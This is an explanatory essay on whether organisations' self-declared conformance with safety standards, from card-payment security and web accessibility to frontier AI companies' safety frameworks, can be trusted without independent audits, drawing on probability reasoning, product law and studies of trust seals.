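# Can self-declared safety conformance claims be trusted without independent checking?

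## What a conformance declaration says and how much it can tell a reader

A conformance declaration is a statement by an organisation, on its own authority, that it or its product meets a written standard. Shops make such declarations about the security of card payments, website owners about access for disabled users, and app developers about the personal data their apps collect. Since 2023, AI companies have published safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities a company tests for and the safeguards each finding triggers. The companies now declare that they follow these frameworks. In all these fields, the organisation that makes the declaration (the declarant) often also carries out the assessment behind it. People disagree about how far to rely on these declarations without an independent check, meaning one by a party that neither made the product nor gains from a favourable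 result.

For example, some merchants may assess themselves against the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which applies to businesses that store, process or transmit card data. An online shop might fill in the PCI Security Standards Council's *Self-Assessment Questionnaire D for Merchants and Attestation of Compliance* (2024), a form of more than 100 pages. For each requirement, the shop marks one of five responses, including "In Place", "Not Applicable" and "Not in Place". If no requirement is marked "Not in Place", an executive selects "Compliant" and signs the form, which includes a confirmation that the shop will maintain its controls at all times. An outside assessor signs only if one took part in the assessment.

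A stranger who sees that signature can infer that a named officer has taken responsibility for the answers. The word "Compliant" adds little, because it follows mechanically from what the shop marked. It may also cover only part of the standard, since a shop that leaves requirements out must mark them "Not Tested" and call the assessment partial, but can still select "Compliant" for the rest. One sample entry on the form describes a hosting company that reviewed only the physical access requirement and excluded the other eleven. A copy of the form on the Nebraska State Treasurer's website has a ready-made entry stating that the payment service provider covers every requirement marked "Not Applicable". A merchant that keeps this entry relies on another company's assessment for part of its own declaration. The safety of the card data depends on facts that aren't on the form, above all how often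 shops that fall short of the standard sign anyway.

### Who does the assessing

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2020) classifies assessments by the assessor's relation to the product, process or organisation being assessed. In a first-party assessment, the provider assesses its own product. A consultant whom the provider hires and controls still counts as first party. A second-party assessor, such as a buyer, a consumer group or a regulator that protects the public, has a user's interest in the product. A third-party assessor, such as a certification body, is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product.

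ISO defines independence as freedom from another organisation's control or authority, and impartiality as objectivity about the outcome. An assessor can be independent without being impartial. For example, a certifier that no client controls may still want the client's business next year. A regulator, which ISO classes as a second party, may have nothing to gain from a pass. Readers therefore cannot tell from the label "third party" whether a check is both independent and impartial.

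ISO also reserves the word "declaration" for a statement by the first party and "certification" for one by a third party. Neither gives the reader a legal guarantee by itself. ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2004), or ISO/IEC 17050-1, sets the general rules for a supplier's declaration of conformity, and ISO reconfirmed it in 2025. Under these rules, a declaration is meant to give assurance and make clear who is responsible. The supplier must base it on the results of a suitable activity such as testing or auditing, identify the product and the requirements, and withdraw or restrict the declaration when it no longer holds. The supplier remains responsible even if it cites an outside laboratory's report. ISO recommends that someone other than the signatory review the results, and it rejects the term "self-certification" because readers could confuse it with the work of a certification body.

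A declaration in this form is much more than a bare assertion, but the supplier may do all the testing in-house, and no outside review is required.

### Four common kinds of declaration

Website owners declare conformance with the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), an international standards body. A conformance claim is a formal, optional statement that pages meet one of the guidelines' three levels (A, AA or AAA). In a draft method for evaluators, W3C (2026) warns that nobody can make such a claim for an entire site after evaluating only a sample, since the unexamined pages may contain errors. An accessibility statement is a less formal public page. Whitted explains that owners use it to describe the site's status, its known problems and a way to make contact, and that it typically includes a conformance claim. Software vendors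 fill in a Voluntary Product Accessibility Template (VPAT), marking how far a product supports each criterion of the standard, and give the resulting report to prospective buyers. Disabled users, purchasing officers and regulators read these documents. Anyone with a browser and the right expertise can check a public page, although software can fully automate only a minority of the checks. W3C's *Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 2* carries the notice "Claims are not verified by W3C" next to its conformance logos.

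Far fewer people read the PCI self-assessment questionnaire (SAQ). The merchant's executive signs it and sends it to a card brand or to the acquirer, the bank that processes the merchant's card payments. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Is the PCI DSS Attestation of Compliance intended to be shared?* (2023), merchants share the signed attestation with organisations that request it, so a shopper will rarely see one. The council writes the standard and trains assessors but does not enforce compliance, according to its *What is the involvement of the PCI SSC on the compliance validation* (2013). The card brands enforce it, each through its own programme. An assessor with access to the merchant's systems could check nearly every answer, but a scan from outside reaches only the part that faces the internet.

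App developers make two overlapping declarations about personal data. The privacy policy is a legal text whose promises and wording the developer chooses. The privacy label is a short summary that users see before they download, in categories defined by the app store's operator. Apple's *About privacy information on the App Store* describes the label's content as self-reported by the developer. Google tells developers that they alone are responsible for accurate declarations because only they have all the information, though it may act when it learns of a discrepancy. Researchers do lack some of that information, since they can record what an app sends from a phone but not what the company does with the data once it reaches a server.

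AI developers write the safety frameworks against which they declare conformance. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that it introduced the idea in 2023, that the first company piloted such a policy that September, and that twelve developers have since published one. A company makes a declaration only when it states that a model, or its own conduct, meets the framework or a law that refers to it. California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier AI Act) and the European Union's AI Act now give companies occasion to make such statements. Anthropic has published a compliance framework for SB 53 that covers threats such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and sabotage by the AI itself, and OpenAI (2026) has published one that explains how its practices align with the Californian and European requirements. When a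 watchdog group alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was "confident in our compliance". Regulators, customers and the public read these statements, but few of them can examine the model, its test results or the company's internal decisions, which a check would require.

### How a declaration can mislead

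The simplest failure is a declaration that was false when the declarant made it. MacRumors' *More Than a Dozen Apps With 'Misleading or Flat-Out Inaccurate' Privacy Labels* (2021) describes a game whose label read "No Data Collected" while the game sent the phone's advertising identifier to Facebook, Google and Unity. It was one of more than a dozen apps with misleading or wrong labels that Geoffrey Fowler of *The Washington Post* found in a spot check. The spot check proves that such labels exist, but we can't calculate how common they are without knowing how many apps Fowler examined.

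Other declarations are true at first but become false when the product or the rules change. W3C cautions that even minor changes can make an evaluation from the development stage obsolete, and that owners should not base claims about the finished product on such an evaluation. This is a constant risk with software, because an update can change an app's behaviour while the label stays the same. A checker who tests the product on a single day cannot tell whether the declaration became false or was false from the start without dated evidence of what the product did when the declarant signed.

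A declaration can also be too vague to disprove. W3C's *Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 2.2* avoids this by using testable criteria. At level AA, for example, ordinary text must have a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 with its background. AI safety frameworks are often looser. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which grades AI companies, finds that leading developers' frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and clear decision authority. If a company promises to keep a risk "acceptable" without stating what level would be unacceptable, no test result can contradict the promise.

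Finally, a declaration can be precise, current and true, and still mislead because the standard requires little. Mozilla faults Google's data safety form for this. The form exempts data that an app shares with "service providers" and data the developer regards as anonymised, so a developer can truthfully report no sharing while passing data to other firms. The risk is greater where the declarant can rewrite the standard. METR lists Anthropic's safety framework at version 2.2, while *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* puts it at version 3.3 by May 2026. A revision may tighten a policy as easily as loosen it, but a company's statement that it follows its framework means little until the reader knows which version it refers to and what changed.

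A false declaration may come from error or from deceit. A shopkeeper may wrongly mark "In Place" on a bank's form because he misread a question about encryption, or because he knows the answer is no but the bank wants the form back by Friday. Much of what goes wrong probably falls between the two. The newsletter modelrepublic, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original framework, as recalling that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not say that any declaration was false, but people under that pressure may read an ambiguous test as a pass and sincerely believe it.

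Someone deciding whether to trust a declaration doesn't need to distinguish error from lying, because the product falls short either way. The distinction matters when choosing a remedy, because clearer forms and better testing tools reduce error, while only the prospect of exposure and punishment deters a determined liar. Proving that a declarant lied takes evidence of what they knew, not just a test result that contradicts the declaration.

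### The chance that a declarant conforms

Suppose the standard is clear enough that every organisation either meets it or does not. Let p be the share of organisations that conform, a the share of conforming organisations that declare, and b the share of non-conforming organisations that declare. Bayes' theorem then gives the chance that a declarant conforms:

P(conforms | declares) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

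The numerator is the share of all organisations that both conform and declare conformance. The denominator adds the share that declare conformance without conforming, so the fraction is the share of declarations that are true.

As an illustration, suppose there are 1,000 organisations, with p = 0.30, a = 0.95 and b = 0.60. Then 285 of the 300 that conform declare, as do 420 of the 700 that do not. A reader who picks one of the 705 declarations at random has about a 40% chance (285 in 705) of picking a true one. This is not much higher than the 30% the reader would have assumed without a declaration. If a check removes 70% of the false declarations and none of the true ones, b falls to 0.18, leaving 126 false declarations and 285 true ones, and the chance rises to about 69%. If the check also wrongly removed a tenth of the true declarations, the chance would be about 67%.

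The ratio of a to b determines how strongly a declaration counts as evidence of conformance. When conforming and non-conforming organisations declare equally often, the ratio is 1 and the declaration carries no information. This happens, for example, when a buyer accepts bids only from suppliers that declare conformance and nobody checks further. Every supplier then declares, and the chance that a declaring supplier conforms stays at p. The absence of a declaration can be more informative than a declaration. In the first example, only 15 of the 295 organisations that make no declaration conform, about 5%.

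How much trust a declaration deserves also depends heavily on the starting share p. With a and b as in the first example, a declarant has about an 86% chance of conforming in a field where 80% of organisations meet the standard, but only about an 8% chance in a field where 5% do.

Lapsed declarations enter the formula through b. If a fifth of the 285 truthful declarants later fall below the standard and don't withdraw their declarations, only 228 of the 705 declarations, or 32%, remain true, even though the lapsed ones were true when signed. The formula can't be applied to vague declarations, because no fact determines who conforms. It can be applied when the standard is weak, but p may then be close to 1 and nearly every declaration true while the product remains unsafe.

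Of the three numbers, b is the one that evidence most needs to supply. Conforming organisations usually have good reason to declare, which keeps a high, and a survey of a field can estimate p whether or not anyone declares anything. But b depends on how easy the standard is to misjudge, what a declaration is worth to the declarant, and how likely exposure is, and it can differ widely from one field to the next. Researchers seldom observe it directly. When they test a sample of declarations they learn f, the share of declarations that are false, which is about 60% in the first example. To recover b they also need d, the share of all organisations that declare, and p:

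b = fd / (1 − p)

With f = 0.596, d = 0.705 and p = 0.30, the formula gives b = 0.60, which is close to f only by coincidence. If only 200 of the 1,000 organisations had declared, with the same share of false declarations, b would have been about 0.17.

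## The case for relying on declarations backed by law and reputation

Defenders of self-declaration expect b, the share of non-conforming organisations that declare conformance anyway, to be low wherever a false declaration has consequences for the declarant. They argue that the declarant knows its product better than anyone else, and that outside checks are slow and expensive, with too few qualified people to do them. Regulators, courts and customers can also hold the signatory to a signed statement. Governments have relied on this reasoning in product law for decades.

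### Self-declaration in product law

A manufacturer that puts the CE mark on a kettle declares that the kettle meets all the European Union rules that apply to it. *Decision No 768/2008/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008), a template for later European Union product laws, gives the official reason for leaving the assessment to the manufacturer, which is that the manufacturer knows the design and production process in detail and is therefore "best placed to carry out the complete conformity assessment procedure".

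A manufacturer can put a kettle on sale on its own word, but it takes on legal duties by doing so. Under the template, the European Union requires the manufacturer to draw up technical documentation, keep it for a set period after the product goes on sale, and make sure that later units still conform. By affixing the mark, the manufacturer takes full responsibility for conformity. Manufacturers and importers of non-compliant products are liable for damages under the EU's product liability rules. National authorities must watch the market for offenders, and inspectors can test products after they go on sale.

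The EU allows self-declaration only for some products. The template gives lawmakers a range of procedures, from least to most stringent, to match to the level of risk. Makers of ordinary household electrical goods assess their own products. A toy maker may do so only if it has applied European standards that cover all the safety requirements. Lifts, respirators and medical devices above the lowest risk class need assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has designated. Medicines, food and chemicals have their own regimes. Under the AI Act, providers of most of the listed high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, will assess their own systems, while some biometric systems will need a notified body.

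In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) accepts a supplier's declaration of conformity for many devices that give off radio energy only as a by-product, such as computer monitors. The supplier makes sure the device meets interference limits, keeps the records and names a responsible party in the United States, but sends the FCC nothing unless asked. The FCC created this procedure in 2017 by merging two older ones, to simplify the rules and lighten the burden on suppliers. It requires certification by an outside body for the devices most likely to cause harmful interference, including phones, Wi-Fi routers and most other transmitters. It also bars companies on its national security list, such as Huawei, from using the declaration, whatever the device, because a declaration gives little assurance when the government distrusts the company making it.

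Frontier AI fits these precedents badly in two ways. Both governments keep self-declaration mainly for products whose failure would do limited harm, whereas AI safety frameworks deal with risks such as biological weapons. Inspectors can also check a claim about a kettle by buying one and testing it, but they can't get an AI company's internal test records that way. Defenders of self-declaration can reply that the EU and the FCC had mature standards and accredited laboratories for the riskier products, which AI doesn't have yet.

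### The disclosure argument

Economists have a more general argument that markets can draw out honest statements. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981. In the simplest case, a seller knows the quality of its product and buyers don't. The seller can reveal the quality at no cost or stay silent, but it can't lie, because buyers can verify whatever it says.

Suppose five firms sell products with safety scores of 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20, and buyers pay a price equal to the score they expect. The argument then runs as follows:

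1. If all five stay silent, buyers can't tell them apart and pay each the average, 60.
2. The firms with scores of 100 and 80 would earn more by revealing them, so they disclose.
3. Buyers now know that a silent firm scores 60, 40 or 20. They pay silent firms 40, and the firm with 60 discloses.
4. The average of the remaining two is 30, so the firm with 40 discloses as well.
5. Only the worst firm is still silent, and buyers correctly read its silence as a score of 20.

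Under this argument, sellers will disclose without a legal requirement if buyers assume the worst about whatever a seller leaves out. Each firm that discloses makes buyers more suspicious of those that don't.

The result weakens if disclosure is expensive. If proving a score costs 15, the firm with 40 nets 25 by disclosing and 30 by staying silent. It therefore stays silent, as the worst firm does, and buyers can no longer tell the two apart. Silence is also weaker evidence of a bad result when buyers aren't sure that the firm has the information, since an AI company may never have tested its model for a particular dangerous ability.

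The argument fails if buyers can't verify statements, which is the case where a equals b. A firm with a score of 20 can then claim 100 as easily as a firm that earned it. So every firm claims 100, and buyers learn to ignore the claim and go back to paying everyone 60.

Liability can fix this if the penalty for lying is large enough. If buyers believed such claims, the worst firm would gain 80 by claiming 100. To deter it, the penalty multiplied by the chance of exposure must exceed 80. With a one-in-ten chance of exposure, the penalty has to exceed 800. The disclosure argument therefore still requires some checking, but occasional checks can support many honest declarations if the consequences of failing one are severe.

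### Knowledge, cost and speed in AI

The argument from knowledge carries over easily to AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop the most advanced models, holds that outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" a company's internal safety processes. One reason, according to its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), is that internal teams have deep knowledge of their systems and how they developed them. An outsider who wants to repeat a company's test may need a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, which are often hard to obtain. The forum still sees value in outsiders because they can catch errors in the original tests or try methods the company didn't think of. Its members are the companies that outsiders would examine, so they have an interest in keeping such checks optional.

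Developers know their products best, which is a good reason for them to run the tests. But that knowledge also makes them best able to hide faults, so outsiders have less reason to believe the results they report. The case for relying on declarations therefore depends on liability as well.

One argument for relying on declarations is that independent checking is expensive and qualified assessors are scarce. According to the Frontier Model Forum, few organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely, and few people combine skill in testing AI with expertise in a field such as biosecurity. Albergotti (2026), in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance*, reports that METR's investigation of a single hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face used $400,000 worth of AI tokens, the units in which AI companies bill for use. OpenAI paid for them. Most small research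 groups could not afford that sum, but it is only 0.08% of $500 million, the annual revenue above which California's SB 53 imposes its full duties. For companies that large, cost is a weak objection to independent checking, and the shortage of qualified assessors is a stronger one.

Speed matters more to developers than the fee. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, points out in his newsletter Hyperdimensional (*What Should Be Done*, June 2026) that a company earns back much of the cost of training a model in the few months before competitors catch up. Each week of delay cuts into that period. Ball was writing about government approval before release, and the objection is weaker against an audit that runs alongside the company's work. But by the time an annual audit report appears, the company may have replaced the model it covers.

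### Ball's defence of flexible law

Fast change also affects who should write the rules. SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act let developers decide what their safety frameworks contain. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Critics call this a gap. Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (February 2026), calls it a limitation in one light and "a strength in another".

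Ball argues that nobody yet knows what the best safeguards are, that officials who tried to write them down would probably make safety practices worse, and that advanced AI will change which standards are feasible and which are desirable. Ball expects technologists to work out good standards through experience with real users, and considers the leading companies best placed to write the first versions. Ball therefore called the existing arrangement, in which the public trusts the companies with the details, "the best option on the table".

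Ball still wants private expert bodies, under government oversight, to verify that companies follow their standards, perhaps as a condition of insurance. Ball compares the new laws to a rule that makes Walmart publish its income but provides for no auditors, so investors cannot tell whether the figure is right. Ball argues that verification matters more when the company writes the standard itself. Ball has interests on both sides of the question. By June 2026 Ball was about to join OpenAI and had disclosed ties to organisations that promote or sell independent verification and AI insurance.

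Anthropic has moved in the same direction. In July 2025, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* proposed something close to the pure view. Large developers would publish their frameworks and certify their own compliance, and the law would forbid them to lie about it. Anthropic warned that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because evaluation methods go out of date within months. By June 2026, the company had concluded in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient", and it proposed that every frontier developer engage at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review of its tests and risk reports. It cited the growing capabilities of models, including its own Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities.

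### The objection to mandatory audits

Trade associations have resisted compulsory checks most firmly. Illinois requires large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. Amy Bos of NetChoice, which represents internet businesses, testified against the bill in May. In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Bos (2026) objects that AI safety auditing has no agreed method or system for licensing auditors. She also argues that because the bill forbade "unreasonable" risk without defining it, auditors would have no fixed requirement to test against, and the audit would become "theater". Even after amendments had clarified who could act as an auditor, a representative of TechNet, another industry group, told legislators that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" (WTTW News, *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*).

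Vagueness hurts self-declaration as much as it hurts auditing, however, since the company's own executive has no fixed requirement to declare against either.

Bos also argues that audits favour incumbents, because large companies absorb compliance costs more easily than startups do. A fixed cost does weigh more heavily on smaller companies. A $1 million audit would take 0.2% of a company's revenue if it earns $500 million a year, but only 0.005% if it earns $20 billion. Ball shares the worry and adds that the checking bodies might join the industry in lobbying for rules that keep newcomers out. However, the Illinois audits apply only to large frontier developers, so most startups would never face one. The burden would fall on companies that had just grown past the threshold, or on smaller ones if customers began to expect audits from everyone.

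The EU faced a similar problem in product law and chose not to exempt small firms, because an exemption might suggest that their products were second-rate. It told lawmakers to consider firms' size when choosing assessment procedures, and told outside assessors to keep their demands proportionate.

### Liability for a false statement

If nobody routinely checks declarations, the threat of punishment has to deter false ones. Illinois prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with a framework. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, which exempts statements made in good faith.

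Such a ban also protects insiders, because, as Anthropic argued in 2025, existing whistleblower protections cover an employee who reports lying about compliance once that lying is illegal. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* suggests that judges and juries could also use published frameworks to decide what counts as reasonable care. But according to the same article, after California's legislators removed a planned audit requirement from SB 53, catching a violation came to depend almost entirely on somebody inside the company speaking up.

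The fines are small for companies of this size. At a one-in-ten chance of exposure, a $1 million fine has an expected cost of $100,000, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue earns in less than two hours. Most of the deterrent therefore has to come from reputation, through lost customers, higher insurance costs and career damage for whoever signed the declaration. If exposure also cost the company 2% of its annual revenue, the expected cost would rise to $1.1 million, which may still be less than it would gain by releasing a model a week early.

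The good-faith exemption protects companies that make honest mistakes, and without it companies might say as little as possible. But it may also protect a company that sincerely believes its model is safe after testing it carelessly.

### What the view predicts

If the view is right, we would expect false declarations to be rare, or wrong only about minor faults, in fields where exposure is likely and penalties are heavy. Organisations that fall short would stay silent, admit the gap or fix it before they sign. When a government raises the penalty or the chance of exposure, some organisations that have already declared conformance would withdraw or qualify their declarations. Where outsiders can't verify anything and nobody has been penalised, almost every organisation would declare conformance, and readers would learn very little from the declarations.

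Defenders could explain away any result that contradicts the first prediction by saying afterwards that the penalties weren't real. In a fair test, the penalties have to be assessed without reference to the error rate, based on how large they are, how often anyone has paid them and how easily an outsider can detect a false declaration. Many serious false declarations in a field that scores high on all three would count heavily against the view. Whether penalties change behaviour in practice is a separate question, and answering it requires enforcement records as well as error rates.

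## The case for independent checking, and the case that checking is not enough

Penalties deter false declarations only if somebody can show that the declarations are false, and outsiders often can't see the evidence they would need to do that. Some critics conclude that a declaration deserves no weight until an independent party has examined it. Others think an examination may add little, because the checker may apply a weak standard or depend for its income on the party it is checking.

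### Why outsiders can't judge for themselves

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest argument for independent checks of AI companies. Much of the evidence about a model's safety is confidential, and some of it should stay that way, because details of how safeguards work could help an attacker get around them. Interpreting the evidence takes expertise that most customers and officials lack, and the company that holds the evidence benefits from a good result.

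Publishing more would therefore solve only part of the problem. A customer with a company's test results would still need to know whether the testers had tried hard enough to draw out a dangerous ability, and whether the company had softened or withheld any bad findings.

Safety staff may also face pressure to narrow a test or sign off early to meet a launch date, and members of a close-knit team may not voice their doubts. Outsiders are less exposed to both pressures. British and American government institutes have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. These cases show that outsiders can find faults that insiders missed or tolerated, but they don't show how often this happens, because companies choose whether to take part.

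Brundage and colleagues propose "frontier AI auditing", in which independent experts would verify a company's safety and security claims and judge its practices against relevant standards. The auditors would see confidential records, examine the model's internals and interview staff. They would assess the whole company as well as its products, since a model can cause harm even if the company only uses it internally. They would report an assurance level, a grade for how much confidence the audit justifies. Because governments struggle to hire enough specialists, private organisations would do most of the auditing, under rules set by governments. In late 2025, by contrast, most outside evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user. Those with more usually worked under confidential contracts, and developers could influence the timing, scope and publication of their work.

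The proposal describes public information as valuable but insufficient, and audits as an addition to a company's own tests. The stricter view, that unchecked declarations are uninformative, is correct only when organisations that fall short declare as often as those that conform (b equals a). Several of the more than 40 contributors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems, and those organisations could gain business from an audit requirement. Dean Ball is also a contributor, which fits with Ball's support for private verification, although being listed doesn't imply agreement with every claim.

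### Self-assessment in defence contracting

US defence contractors worked for years under much the same arrangement that defenders of self-declaration recommend. Their contracts gave them until the end of 2017 to meet 110 security requirements for protecting sensitive government information, and they assessed their own compliance. MITRE (2024), a non-profit that runs federally funded research centres, told the Pentagon that this combination of contractual obligations and self-assessment was "not an effective deterrent". It cited the number and nature of the intrusions since 2017, many, if not all, of which involved contractors that had failed to put basic controls in place. MITRE concluded that only in-person, independent audits could ensure that contractors met their obligations.

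Intrusions prove that some contractors fell short of the security requirements, but they don't show what share did, or how many of those had declared that they met them. A defender of self-declaration could also blame the failures on weak enforcement. MITRE helped develop the requirements and must meet them itself, so it knows the system well but isn't a detached observer.

MITRE also objected to a plan to let some contractors assess themselves while others doing similar work paid for certification. It said the self-assessed firms would save so much time and money that they would gain a "dramatic competitive advantage", and the certified firms would question why they had sought certification.

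MITRE expected very few contractors to pass a first audit, and warned that the Pentagon might not find enough certified suppliers. It asked whether the Pentagon could drop requirements that many firms failed, or lower the pass mark. A strict check can create pressure to weaken the standard, at least when the buyer can't do without the firms that fail.

### Adverse selection

When nobody checks a declaration, the organisations with the most to hide often gain the most from making it. Economists call the result adverse selection, in which an offer disproportionately attracts the people or firms the other side would least like to deal with, because only they know their own faults. George Akerlof described the problem in 1970 using the market for used cars, where buyers can't tell which cars are bad ones, or "lemons".

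Suppose a website can buy a trust seal for $8,000 a year without an inspection. A well-known shop wouldn't buy it, because customers already trust the shop and the seal would bring in only $5,000. An unknown shop that secretly sells its customers' email addresses would buy it, because it would gain $20,000. Displaying the seal would then be a sign that a shop is dishonest. If the seal were free, both shops would display it and customers would learn nothing from it. An inspection that caught four in five dishonest shops would reduce the second shop's expected gain to $4,000, which is less than the fee, so it would no longer be worth buying.

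Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, found this pattern among websites certified by TRUSTe, a company that charged them up to $7,999 a year and relied mainly on their own assessments. Edelman compared these sites with other popular ones using ratings from SiteAdvisor, whose software signed up to websites to count the resulting junk mail and installed their downloads to look for spyware. Of the 924 certified sites, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of more than half a million uncertified ones. An untrustworthy site was about 2.2 times as likely as a trustworthy one to be certified. Certified sites still did worse after Edelman adjusted for their popularity and type, and when the comparison covered only sites with sign-up forms or downloads.

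TRUSTe's membership also seems to have worsened over time. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later ratings, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. Edelman suggests that reputable early members gave the seal a good reputation, which worse sites could then exploit while users were slow to notice the change.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study's conclusion, replying that about 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful one had to change its policies, practices or website first. Both this reply and Edelman's figures could be correct, because they measured different things. TRUSTe's standard dealt mainly with privacy, and a site that sent its users hundreds of emails a week could still qualify. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, argued that users took the seal as a general sign of good conduct.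 The figures therefore show that the seal misled users, but not that the certified sites had broken TRUSTe's rules.

A rival privacy seal from the Better Business Bureau involved a more detailed evaluation, and only 3 of its 287 sites (1%) were untrustworthy, but the difference from uncertified sites was not statistically significant. The stricter process was also slow. The bureau had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

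Industry programmes can fail in a similar way. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) names adverse selection as one obstacle, along with free riding, since one firm's failure often harms the whole industry. American chemical companies started one such programme, Responsible Care, in 1989, and *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox) studied its effects. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that, in a sample of 1,500 companies, members improved their pollution control more slowly than the industry as a whole, after allowing for plant size and type of product. Membership cost little, and the programme had no means of enforcing its rules.

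Investors seem to have given the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme credit anyway. After it began, an accident at one chemical company did less damage to the share prices of others, according to the Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*. Tuck's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* summarises King's finding that the more successful industry programmes often use third parties to check compliance.

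Unlike with web seals, most leading frontier AI developers already publish safety frameworks, so a reader learns little from the fact that a developer has one. The effect on competition is more worrying. Brundage and colleagues argue that responsible developers pay more for safety while less cautious ones make similar claims at lower cost. If customers can't tell them apart, the responsible developers have to accept lower profits or cut back on safeguards.

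Public test scores may not be enough to expose poor AI systems. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) simulates a market in which some poor systems are as accurate as the good ones but fall short in another respect, so accuracy scores reveal only some of the poor systems. In this market, fully disclosing quality removes the adverse selection. Even a simple badge can help if it reliably flags bad systems, but someone has to make sure that it does.

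### Checks against weak standards

Even an honest and thorough checker would have certified many of the worst sites in Edelman's study if TRUSTe's rules allowed what those sites did. Brittney Gallagher of The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, raises the same objection to AI audits in modelrepublic. Gallagher writes that Anthropic's legally binding compliance framework for SB 53 is much thinner than its voluntary safety policy and defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to meet.

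Gallagher expects companies that write their own rules to converge on the weakest ones, because a company with stricter rules than its rivals is at a competitive disadvantage. In American financial auditing, by contrast, a non-profit board overseen by a federal regulator writes the accounting standards, so a company can't choose the rules its auditor checks its accounts against.

Standards from outside the company can also lack substance. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) gives the example of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. It requires a business to set objectives such as fairness, assess the effects of its systems and keep records, but lets the business decide the technical details. An accurate certificate can therefore reveal little about how safe a product is.

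They contrast this with a Chinese standard for generative AI that sets numerical limits. Developers must keep at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. An auditor can clearly fail a model under this standard, although a model that passes may still be dangerous in ways the questions don't cover.

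Brundage and colleagues concede that existing laws contain few substantive standards, but the auditors they propose would apply regulations and industry best practice as well as the company's own rules, and could choose their own tests and criteria.

Even an audit that only checks a company against its own framework might find breaches, since Gallagher alleges that OpenAI, Google and xAI departed from theirs. An auditor can also establish which tests a company ran and what the results were, so that readers can judge those results by a stricter standard than the company's. This is probably the best answer to the objection that the company's standard may be too weak, but it only works if the auditor publishes these facts along with the verdict.

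### Licensed private regulators

An auditor who chooses the criteria also helps decide how much risk the public must accept. Hadfield and Clark think that decision belongs to elected governments, which lack the technical skill to turn it into detailed rules. They propose a "regulatory market" to divide the work. (Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies such a scheme could regulate.)

In a regulatory market, the government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve it. Each company covered by the law must hire a licensed regulator, which sets detailed requirements, monitors the company and can impose penalties. The company may switch to a cheaper or more efficient regulator, but every regulator must achieve the same outcome. The government audits the results and can suspend or revoke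 a licence. Under this system, the government might need to supervise five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies.

The scheme is easiest to picture where the government can measure the outcome, as it can with car accidents. But the government can't wait for biological attacks to find out which regulator has been lax. For that risk, Hadfield and Clark suggest that an expert group decide whether a regulator's tests justify "high confidence" that a model would not help terrorists make certain toxins. This puts the decision under public control, but it relies on the kind of expert judgement that critics of AI audits call subjective.

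Competition is also harder to sustain when there are few companies to regulate, and a regulator with only three possible clients would find it hard to fail one of them. Hadfield and Clark accept that two or three developers may not support a market of private regulators. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models the proposal mathematically, also raises the question of whether start-up regulators could survive or avoid being bought by AI companies.

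Hadfield and Clark warn that private regulators might help their clients cheat, and they cite two earlier failures of oversight. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies were protected from liability for their errors and had no formal government supervision. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the American aviation regulator had too little money to oversee Boeing's certification work properly. The proposal therefore still depends on a government willing to pay for supervision and to punish a regulator that fails.

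### Who audits the auditors

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. The companies are due to settle their control standards in January, after they have chosen their auditors.

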